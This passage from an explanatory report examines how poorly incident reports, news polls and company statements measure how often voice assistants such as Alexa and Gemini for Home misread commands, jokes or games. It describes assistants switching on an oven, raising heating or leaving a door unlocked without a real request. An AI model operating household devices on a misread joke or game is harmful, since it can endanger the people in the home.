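Incident reports don't show how often something happens. By Amazon's 2023 count, customers used Alexa to control devices hundreds of millions of times a week. If one in a million of those commands had caused a wrong action, there would have been at least 100 wrong actions a week, or more than 5,000 a year. News coverage might have looked the same if the true number had been ten times higher or lower.

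Polls attached to news stories don't reliably measure how common a fault is, because people who read about a fault are more likely than others to have experienced it. In a poll in Horne's article, 29% of 598 votes described Gemini in Android Auto as too chatty and unreliable, and 5% were from people who loved it.

Near misses mostly go unrecorded. The owner of the burned potatoes wrote that he might never have realized his oven had come on if he hadn't left the potatoes inside. A misread joke can be even harder to notice. If someone jokes about the Arctic and the agent raises the heating, the only sign may be a slightly warm room. Parents who find the front door unlocked after a castle game may assume one of them forgot to lock it.

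Amusing stories, by contrast, get far more attention than their consequences justify. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has 35 reports under the incident that includes the dollhouse broadcast. Among them, Fox News reported attempted orders and iTech Post reported delivered dollhouses, so a count of reports would include the same doubtful story many times. Hagar's thermostat did change, but it was mentioned in only one line of a light-hearted radio item.

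Most explanations of these incidents come from the companies involved, which have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. June blamed its customers and Alexa. Amazon's explanation for Alexa's laughter covered only some of the reported laughs. Google often announces that it has fixed a fault without saying what caused it, and it warns in its release notes that Gemini helped write them and that they may need correcting.

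None of the cases described here involved a reported injury, and none establishes that an assistant operated a dangerous device because it misread a joke, a metaphor or a game. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because the opportunity for such incidents is recent. Gemini for Home has preheated ovens by voice only since March 2026, and at the end of May it still didn't support children's accounts. Google has since opened the assistant to the whole family.
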